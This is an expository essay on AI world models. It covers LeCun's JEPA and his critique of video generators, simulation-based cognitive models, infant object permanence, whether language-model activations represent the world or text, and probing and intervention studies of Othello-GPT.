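An agent could try to learn its world model by predicting the next frames of a video. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun gave up on this after about ten years, and gives LeCun's example of why. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, you can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. Dawid and LeCun explain that a network that must give a single prediction learns to output the average of all the possible predictions. If the pen is equally likely to fall left or right, the average frame shows two faint pens, a picture that never occurs.

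LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder network produces from an observation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a version that includes actions. Its training works as follows, with invented numbers for a film of a trolley that rolls past a tree:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into an embedding, here (2, 1), for a trolley two metres along the track that moves at one metre per second.
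2. The predictor takes this embedding and the action, "no push", and outputs its guess for one second later, (3, 1).
3. The encoder turns the observation that really followed into an embedding, (3.2, 1).
4. The squared distance between guess and result is 0.04, and training adjusts both networks to make such errors smaller.

The entries of a real embedding have no such labels, because the encoder has to learn what to include. The method never reconstructs the picture from the embedding. If the encoder included the position of every leaf on the tree, the predictor would keep getting the leaves wrong, so training favours embeddings that leave them out.

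This invites a shortcut. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every observation, the predictor can always guess (0, 0) and never make an error, and the embeddings are useless. Researchers call this collapse. They prevent it by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the current observation, a the action, o′ the next observation, E the encoder and P the predictor. R penalizes collapsed embeddings, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. VICReg, the penalty Meta AI described in 2022, keeps the variance of each entry above a threshold and makes the entries as independent as possible. The embedding then has to contain as much information about the observation as it can while remaining predictable.

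Some uncertain details, such as which way another car will turn, matter too much to leave out of the prediction. To handle them, the predictor can take an extra input, called a latent variable, whose different values lead to different plausible futures. Training has to restrict how much information this variable carries, because otherwise it could encode the outcome that the predictor is supposed to predict.

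To plan, the system applies the predictor repeatedly to imagined actions and compares the final embedding with that of the goal. LeCun also wants to stack several JEPAs, so that a lower level predicts the movements of a cook's hands over milliseconds and a higher level predicts that the cook will mix the batter and then fry it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that a system that plans by generating pixels needs about four minutes to choose an action. Under comparable conditions, V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA that takes actions as input, needs about 16 seconds, which is much faster but still far too slow for the car at the junction.

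### LeCun's case against video generators

By 2026 people were using the term "world model" for several kinds of system. The introduction to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of LeCun's keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV that year, lists video generators, generators of three-dimensional scenes, physics simulators and JEPAs. LeCun accepts only JEPAs as the way forward. The introduction summarises his objection using the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

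Modern video generators avoid the blurred average by producing one sharp possibility. LeCun replies that they cover up the problem by inventing plausible details, according to *LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal's report on another of his 2026 talks. In his slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) writes that a generative architecture must predict every detail in the data, whereas a JEPA can ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable.

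*From language models to world models*, published by the French data protection authority (CNIL), raises a simpler objection. It rejects the term "world model" for OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo because their videos are fixed, so a viewer cannot choose another action halfway through and see what would have happened. Such systems fail LeCun's definition because they lack the action in "state, action, next state".

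But this second objection doesn't apply to every generator. Gamble describes Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, as generating worlds in real time that users can navigate frame by frame. It takes an action and produces what comes next, so nothing in the reinforcement-learning definition excludes it for generating images. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system also learned by reconstructing pixels. LeCun's case against pixels is therefore best read as an engineering prediction about which world models will work well. It may be correct, but he has a stake in the outcome because he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds JEPA-style models and has raised over a billion dollars.

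### Causes, compression and simulation

Melanie Mitchell asks for causal models that are "compressed" and "simulatable", two conditions that go beyond prediction alone.

A system that has learned only the correlation between falling barometers and storms can forecast storms, but it will also forecast one when someone pushes the needle down by hand. A causal model avoids this error because it represents air pressure as the cause of both the reading and the storm. The arrangements of cities and colours in a language model's activations don't include any causes in this sense.

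Compression separates a model from a list of past observations. LeCun's example is the gas law PV = nRT, which links the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and the law describes it without using the position or speed of any of them. Sutskever also argues that prediction leads to a compressed representation, so he and Mitchell agree on compression. A structured set of activations can most easily fail the condition that a model be "simulatable", which means that one can set it to a chosen starting point, run it forward and read off the result.

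Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, builds models that literally meet this condition. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he writes that intelligence begins with the capacity "to model a changing world", to infer its state and the likely effects of one's actions, and to choose actions accordingly. He cites a model by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick that predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the three-dimensional scene from an image and simulates the next few moments in an approximate physics engine, like those in video games. Its predictions closely match people's judgments, although it was not trained on examples of stable and unstable towers.

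The benefit of simulation is that it can be used to answer different questions about a scene. People shown a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks can judge whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor if someone bumped the table. The same simulation predicts these answers almost as well as it predicts their judgments of stability. A classifier trained to label towers "stable" or "unstable" could not be used to answer the question about the bump.

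In later work, Tenenbaum and his colleagues used a language model only to translate a verbal description, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", into a program that sets up the simulation. The combined system predicted people's judgments nearly as well as in the version with images. Tenenbaum takes this as support for treating language as a tool that a separate world model can use. He also admits that in every domain where such models do well, human researchers wrote at least part of the code. Until a system can build these models by itself, their success shows that people's judgments fit a simulator, but leaves open whether some other mechanism could produce the same judgments.

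Tenenbaum and LeCun agree on what a world model has to do but disagree about where it comes from. LeCun expects machines to learn one mostly by watching, as he believes babies do. Tenenbaum argues that the core of it is built into brains from the start, and gives the example of mice, which handle objects skilfully without huge amounts of training data.

### Objects out of sight

LeCun's example of infants is also relevant to persistence. Object permanence means representing an object as still existing and still having a location while one can't perceive it. Meta AI lists it among the things babies learn by observation in their first months. Psychologists disagree about when it appears, because different methods lead to different estimates.

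Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, studied his own three children in the 1920s and 1930s. When an infant reached for a toy, he would cover it with a cloth. Infants younger than about eight months typically stopped reaching and didn't try to lift the cloth. Piaget concluded that the toy no longer existed for the child. Slightly older infants did lift the cloth, but after finding the toy several times in one place, they would watch him hide it in a second place and still search in the first.

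But an infant might fail to search for a hidden toy because it can't plan to remove one object to get another, even if it still represents the toy. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used a test that requires only looking. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a box behind it. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it, about two-thirds of the way through its swing. In the other it swung all the way to the table, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already lost interest in that movement. In 1987 Baillargeon found the same preference in infants of four and a half months, and found no such preference when there was no box.

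An infant can be surprised by the full swing only if it represents that the box still exists, that the box is in the screen's path, and that one solid object can't pass through another. Critics proposed simpler explanations. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants merely prefer to watch more movement, and the full swing has more of it.

Baillargeon's 1986 experiment is harder to explain in this way. Infants of six and eight months saw a box either on a track or just behind it. A screen then hid that part of the track, and a toy car rolled down a ramp, passed behind the screen and came out the other side. The infants looked longer when the box had been on the track. The car's visible movement was identical in both cases, so the amount of movement can't account for the difference.

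This experiment also shows why object permanence requires more than similarity between concepts. Both events contain a box, a track, a screen and a car. An arrangement of concepts might place "car" near "track" and far from "box", but those distances are the same whichever event the infant is watching. The events differ only in where one particular box stood a few seconds earlier. To tell them apart, an infant must represent that box and its location, and keep that representation after the box is out of sight.

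The argument applies to a fixed arrangement of concepts, but a language model's activations contain more than that. They change with the text, and researchers have used them to identify the contents of individual beakers described in the text. Experiments on AI systems test whether such records persist when the text stops mentioning an object.

### General knowledge and a running record

A system can know a lot about keys without knowing where Anna's are. Its general knowledge covers what keys are for and where people tend to keep them, and does not change with what Anna does today. A running record contains the fact that her keys are in the kitchen drawer, and goes out of date as soon as someone moves them.

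Suppose that Anna's brother takes the keys out of the drawer and puts them in her coat, and that the system sees them there.

| What the system has | What it can conclude from seeing the keys in the coat |
|---|---|
| General knowledge only | The keys are in a coat, which is an ordinary place for keys. |
| General knowledge and a running record | The keys were in the drawer, so someone has moved them. |

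To notice that a particular set of keys has moved, a system must compare where they are now with a record of where they were. A perfect map of how keys, coats and drawers relate would not help, because it is equally normal for keys to be in a coat or a drawer.

An observer can, however, detect a change from general knowledge alone if the new state is abnormal or the change leaves traces. Someone who sees a vase in pieces on the floor can tell that something has happened, even without having seen it whole, because vases don't start out in pieces. But most changes that matter in daily life, such as a meeting that moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, lead from one ordinary state to another.

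Advocates of world models often ask for such memory, but they usually list it separately from the world model. AMI Labs says on its site that it is building systems that "have persistent memory", and lists this apart from understanding the real world and from reasoning and planning. It doesn't specify what the memory should contain or how long it should last. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun lists memory after world models and before planning. His 2022 architecture also puts short-term memory in a separate module, but the world-model module is meant to estimate parts of the current state that perception doesn't provide, such as a box behind a screen.

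### Whether prediction and persistence are one demand

A chess engine predicts without lasting memory. From a given position, it can work out exactly what any sequence of moves would lead to, and it searches through millions of them. It needs no memory of past games. The history of the current game matters only through a few facts that are part of the state, such as whether a king has moved and lost the right to castle. An engine given the position and these facts can take over in the middle of a game.

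A diary is the opposite case. It may record that Anna put her keys in the drawer on Monday and still contain that sentence thirty years later. But it cannot predict that the keys will be there on Tuesday, or that they will move with the drawer if she carries it to another room; the reader has to infer that. The two examples show that a system can meet either requirement without meeting the other, so anyone who thinks a world model needs both must include both in the definition.

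Tenenbaum accepts this separation in his own designs. He proposes that people assemble "small, bespoke, and transient models" for each problem rather than carry around one giant model of everything. For example, a prototype is given the result of a canoe race, in which Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay, and has to estimate how strong Sam is. It writes a short program with variables for each person's strength and effort, then calculates their likely values. If the information that Kay had barely slept is then added, the prototype adds a variable for tiredness, which should raise its estimate of Sam's strength, since the pair won anyway. The program makes predictions while it exists, but the prototype can discard it afterwards and keep only the general knowledge used to build it.

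When part of the state is hidden, predicting what happens next requires keeping a record of it. A chess engine can do without such a record because the whole board is visible. In Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which neither player sees the other's pieces, a player has to keep track of where those pieces might be, because the legal moves and their effects depend on them. Similarly, the infants who watched the toy car had to remember the box to predict a collision.

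Keeping a record of something that can change also requires prediction. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in the hall, moves left and loses its camera. The transition function gives a probability of 0.9 that it is now in the kitchen and 0.1 that it is still in the hall. A floor sensor then registers tiles, which only the kitchen has, and the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. The two possibilities now have weights of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability that it is in the kitchen rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 97 per cent. Without the transition function, the vacuum cleaner's record would still place it in the hall.

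How long a record must last therefore depends on the task. Baillargeon's infants had to remember the box for a few seconds. A household robot that put the keys away last week needs a record that lasts until someone asks for them.

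## Whether the structure is about the world or about text

A language model trained on text receives the word "Athens" and the words around it, but has no direct contact with the city. Its activations for city names might therefore model how people use those names, and might match the cities' locations only because people write about neighbouring cities in similar words. Assessing this objection requires knowing how accurately word counts alone can map cities, and what makes an activation represent a city rather than a word.

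### Maps from word counts

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990, applies this idea by counting how often each word appears in each document and compressing the table of counts to a few hundred numbers per word. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from such numbers. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) compute one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that other researchers have since used such vectors to predict the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities, and people's ratings of size, danger and temperature.

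Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had findings like these in mind when they doubted whether Llama's map of places was "learned" in their sense. They point out that a linear compression of word counts performs almost as well as the finished GloVe vectors. But their condition concerns the network's input, and Llama's input is a place name, not a table of counts. Llama has to absorb the counts from its training text into its weights, so it would still have learned something, though perhaps only a compressed table of counts.

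Gurnee and Tegmark did not compare Llama with word vectors on their own data, so Barenholtz did. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and trained the same kind of linear probe. Depending on the set of vectors, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 in the published results for Llama 2, and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year in which historical figures died, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Some of the word associations that the probe can use are easy to recognise. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities.

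Averaged vectors are at a disadvantage because San José in Costa Rica and San Jose in California get nearly the same one. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The table compares them with two transformers on the places and people that have an article vector. The correlation within countries is for latitude.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries | R², year of death |
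|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and nearly match Llama 2's on dates. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's, so the match there is less close than R² suggests. The article vectors also have an advantage that no transformer has, because Barenholtz specified which San José he meant.

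A high R² is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed the average position of places in that country, would reach 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Most of Llama's lead over the averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Its ordering of places within countries is weak, although a map should be useful for that.

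Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. He does not claim that language models lack world models, and some of his results suggest that Llama's activations contain more geographic information than his word vectors do. He removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The probe's predictions still correlated with the true order of places within countries, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Richer word associations might account for the remaining correlation, because a single fixed vector is a crude summary of how people use a word.

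He also trained probes with an entire continent left out. On the missing continents, probes on all the representations, including Llama's, did worse than a constant guess at the average position. This is a harder test than leaving out one country. A probe trained without the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes outside its training range, and a linear regression can't represent longitude wrapping around. When a whole period of history was left out, Llama kept a small advantage, with an R² of 0.19 against −0.11 for GloVe.

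### When the probe or the data does the work

A probe can also succeed by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher assigns each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trains the usual probe on these labels. Suppose "Athens" and "Oslo" get random latitudes, and the probe reproduces them when the words appear in new sentences. It must have memorised which latitude goes with each word, and it may have done the same with the true latitudes. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is therefore more informative than the real accuracy alone. Memorising whole names can't explain the results on places, because the test places are new to the probe, but memorising parts of names, such as "-ville", still could.

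To address this, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a random baseline, which means replacing the first part of the network with a random function and training the probe again. A random network scrambles its input but can preserve much of the information in it, so names that end in "-ville" would still produce recognisable activations. If the probe did equally well on these activations, it would not have needed anything the network learned in training.

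Barenholtz ran a related check, using the network's input embeddings instead of random weights. He averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, before any layer had processed them, and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the word vectors. At the selected layer, Llama reached 0.88 for both. So training stores a rough map in the embedding table, and the layers improve on it considerably.

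Sometimes the input already contains everything that a probe finds. Suppose a camera records the position of a child's swing every tenth of a second. The swing's state also includes its speed, which the camera doesn't record. If two successive readings are 10 cm and 12 cm, the speed is about 20 cm per second, which is ten times the second reading minus ten times the first. A linear probe on the raw readings would therefore find the speed. A network trained to predict the next reading might well have the speed in its activations too, but finding it there would not show that the network had discovered a hidden variable.

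The rule of 2n + 1 measurements that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite comes from a theorem that Floris Takens proved around 1980. Two numbers describe the swing, so the rule calls for five readings. The theorem applies only to smooth, deterministic systems, so it does not cover text. It also guarantees only that a reconstruction exists, and the reconstruction may be far too complicated for a linear probe. Researchers can still take the same precaution with language models by running every probe on the input as well as on the activations.

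### How word counts produce circles and maps

In 2026, researchers derived some of the geometry mathematically. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a score for each pair of words:

score(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be by chance. A pair of words scores 1 if they appear together three times as often as they would by chance, 0 if exactly as often, and −1 if a third as often. Methods like Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these scores.

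Suppose that each season's name scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −1 with the opposite season (invented numbers). The following vectors reproduce every score exactly:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| winter | (1, 0) |
| spring | (0, 1) |
| summer | (−1, 0) |
| autumn | (0, −1) |

The words for the four seasons lie in order around a circle, although the method used only counts. For example, the dot product of "winter" and "spring" is 0, and that of "winter" and "summer" is −1.

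The derivation requires that the score of two months depend only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues show that this symmetry holds approximately in Wikipedia. It produces a circle for months and an open curve for years. For places, it produces components that vary slowly across the map, from which a linear probe can recover coordinates. The predictions fit word vectors well and match much of the geometry in large language models.

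Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries, including the rotations of a sphere, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Using word counts from four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in all, they partly recovered the positions of objects in the night sky. The cosine between recovered and true positions averaged 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In five of the seven language models they examined, the activations for these objects had the pattern the theory predicts for a sphere.

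When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, vectors with 1,000 entries still put the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on many other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

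These results explain how a network could acquire the geometry, and both sides can appeal to them. The circle comes from word counts, but the seasons produce the pattern in those counts. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière had already argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that patterns in which words occur together often reflect the structure of the world that speakers are trying to describe. A cartographer could map a city using only taxi drivers' logs. We would call the result a map of the city and not of the logs because of how people use it, and nobody uses a network's activations in quite that way.

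### What makes an activation represent one thing and not another

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, asks whether activations represent things like grapefruits and governments, or only words and syntax. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a state of a brain or machine represent something.

One idea, associated with Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a city is equally likely to be in any of eight regions, the uncertainty about its location is three bits. If a model's activation narrows this to two equally likely regions, one bit remains, so the activation carries two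 bits about the location. But a model trained only on text gets all of this information through the text, so the activation can't carry more information about the city than the text does. The amount of information therefore gives no reason to say that the activation represents the city rather than the text.

Theories based on structural match face the same difficulty. Llama's activations roughly match the globe, while word vectors match the co-occurrence scores almost by construction.

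Whether a representation is accurate can depend on whether it is about the world or about text. Reno, Nevada, lies farther west than Los Angeles, although people often guess the opposite because most of Nevada lies east of California. Suppose a language model's map put Reno east of Los Angeles. The map would be wrong about the Earth but might be right about what people tend to believe. A theory of representation has to explain which standard applies.

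Teleosemantics, which philosophers including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, does this by appealing to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains an item's function as what it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but evolution favoured them because they pump, so pumping is their function. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The leopard call is true when running into a tree would help the monkeys survive. If a harmless spotted animal that looks like a leopard sets off the call, the call is false.

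### The argument from training history

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this theory to language models. It concludes that activations in a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, represent co-occurrence statistics. In its account, fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, then redirects the activations toward human beliefs that people express in texts and in annotations of the model's answers.

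The vervet case suggests how such an argument could go. Later layers respond to an activation by raising or lowering the probabilities of tokens, much as the monkeys respond to a call. Neither pre-training nor fine-tuning favours an activation because it matches the Earth. In pre-training, the response succeeds when the text continues as predicted, whatever the facts are. If most writers put Reno east of Los Angeles, then moving it west in the model's representation, where it actually lies, would make the predictions worse, and training would undo the change. In fine-tuning, people rate the answers, and a rater who believes that Reno lies to the east will prefer the wrong answer.

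This is a more precise version of the grounding objection, which holds that a system that receives only text has nothing to connect its words to things. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. Quentin Ruyant gives a somewhat different answer in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that the models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct.

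In reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and have a suitable history of selection. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they suggest that tuning a model on statements labelled true or false can give it functions directed at the world, because the model then has to align its outputs with how things are. Critics answer that the labels record what the labellers believe. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the selection history of language models depends on human raters for its connection to the world.

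The critics are right that training rewards agreement with the raters even when the raters are wrong. But a child whose geography teacher is mistaken about Reno also gets praise for agreeing with the teacher, and we would normally say the child has a false belief about Reno rather than a true belief about the teacher's opinions. A teleosemanticist can reply that evolution selected the child's brain for dealing with the world, and that nothing similar happened to the network. The argument therefore depends on whether training is the network's whole relevant history, and on whether learning from other people can pass on a connection to the world.

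Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models meet five conditions from different theories of representation: carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, matching the structure of the world, and arising through selection. For the last condition, they argue that training is a kind of selection. The ICML paper disputes what training selects for, so showing that selection took place isn't enough.

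Goldstein and Levinstein could give a better reply. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet vervet calls represent leopards because responding to leopards helped vervets survive. Similarly, training selects only for prediction, but it might favour an activation because it tracked where cities are, which improved prediction. A critic can still object that the location of Reno affects the network's success only through what people write, whereas a leopard can kill a monkey that has heard no warning. Goldstein and Levinstein could also rely on the other four conditions, because an argument from selection history doesn't count against a theory that doesn't depend on history.

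Yetman's theory is one of these. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses it to navigate. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent text or the world, but his conditions suggest a way to investigate the question. If a model's answers about Reno match the city's location across many changes of wording, the behaviour is related to the place, and if they change with the wording, it is related to the text.

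Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The inference fails because it leaves out fine-tuning and because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. This is a good answer to people who dismiss world models solely because of the training objective. It is weaker against the ICML paper, which accounts for fine-tuning and has a theory on which a state's history determines what the state represents, so opponents of the paper have to challenge that theory.

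The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a standard challenge, the case of Swampman, an imaginary exact duplicate of a person that forms in a swamp by chance. Swampman would talk and act like the original, but without a history of selection his thoughts would apparently represent nothing. The same would be true of a network whose weights matched Llama's by accident. Fine-tuning raises a less far-fetched version of the problem. It might leave the activation for Reno almost unchanged, yet on the ICML paper's view the activation would go from representing word statistics to representing beliefs. Some philosophers accept such consequences. Others want a theory that doesn't rely on functions derived from history, and the abstract about grapefruits takes this position too.

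### Images and tools

Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, and on tasks in which the models write and run programs or use other tools. A photograph of Reno records light from Reno, so some of the information in it hasn't passed through anyone's beliefs. This weakens the objection that models have access to the world only through what people write.

Training on images does less to answer the argument from training history. When a network learns to predict the caption of a photograph, training still rewards it for matching what a writer wrote. When it learns to predict missing parts of the photograph, the argument implies that its activations represent regularities among pixels.

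Acting with tools makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. People may have written the tests, but whether the program passes depends on what happens when the computer runs it. If training strengthened the activations that track which files exist because accurate tracking led to more passes, then on the teleosemantic theory those activations would have the function of matching the files, and they would be wrong whenever they failed to match.

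Files on a computer are a small part of the world, and success at programming would not give a model's activation for Reno the function of matching the city's actual location. A single model could therefore represent files directly while its map of cities represented only what people write about cities.

### Tests that would separate the two readings

Barenholtz suggests testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Reno and Los Angeles are one such pair, but a model may have read that Reno lies farther west because people find it surprising. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by training a small language model on stories about imaginary towns, with enough statements of distance and direction to calculate where each town lies. The stories would mention one northern town mostly alongside the food, plants and weather of the south. A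 probe trained on the other towns would place this one in the south if the activations followed word associations, and in the north if they followed the described geography.

If the model placed the town in the north, that would rule out simple co-occurrence as the explanation, but not every regularity in the text, because the town's true position can be calculated from the text. Anyone who claimed that the model represented only text would then have to specify which regularities they meant, and how representing those differs from representing where the towns are.

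The experiment could not settle whether representation depends on history, because identical activations can have different histories. That question may matter less than it seems, however. The ICML paper itself argues that a system can understand things about the world without representations directed at it. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a map's history doesn't matter, so a sufficiently accurate map of cities could count as a world model even if training had favoured it only because it agreed with what people write.

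## Whether the network uses what can be read from it

A network's map of cities could match the Earth closely and still not affect anything the network writes. Suppose that an activation has two entries, and that the later layers compute a score for the word "shut" as 3 times the first entry plus 0 times the second. If the second entry is 1 whenever the door in a story is open and 0 whenever it is closed, a probe will read the state of the door perfectly, but changing that entry will not change the score.

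A network can contain information it doesn't use, for several reasons. Even random weights preserve some information about the input. A layer that computes something useful may leave a trace of something else as a by-product. Information may also appear in the residual stream only after the layers that could have used it have run. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response to that context, and "deployable" if it does play a causal role. The same representation can be deployable for one task and inert for another.

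### The board inside Othello-GPT

The clearest evidence that a network uses its representation of a world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the current colours of discs that may have flipped many times.

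In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data contained no board, rules or information about which squares are adjacent. The researchers trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

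The researchers then gave the networks the beginnings of new games and checked whether the move each network rated most probable was legal. The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, the one trained on championship games 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network 93.29 per cent. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

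The researchers first used linear probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. At every layer, these probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. The best linear probe on a network with random weights was wrong 27 per cent of the time, so training seemed to have added little. The researchers then tried a probe that applies a simple non-linear function between two matrices. Its error fell to 1.7 per cent on the version trained on random games, but stayed above 25 per cent on the network with random weights. If the probe had been computing the board itself, it should have done better on the network with random weights too.

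To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. For example, they would pick a square with a white disc and adjust the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. Editing a single layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen depth onwards. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them.

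Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 such errors, since they still fitted the old board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited boards could not be reached in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for these boards from its training games, so it must compute them from something like a board.

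### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the first linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so it only needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another has the value 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then given by the product of the two values, which a linear probe can't compute from them.

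| Disc | Turn | Value for "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black (1) | 1 |
| Black | White (−1) | −1 |
| White | Black (1) | −1 |
| White | White (−1) | 1 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. But a linear probe can only add weighted entries, and no weighted sum of the two separates black from white. A non-linear probe can approximate the product, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent with the colour labels.

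These directions let the researchers intervene with one addition per layer. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own, and the "empty" direction to erase a disc. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped" and subtracted it to undo a flip.

| Edit by Nanda and colleagues | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
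|---|---|---|
| Change the owner of a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network computes which squares are empty. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four central squares, which start filled, a square is empty if no one has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy each move into the activations of later moves. The vector they add points roughly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Some heads attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. A network would need this to represent discs as "mine" and "yours".

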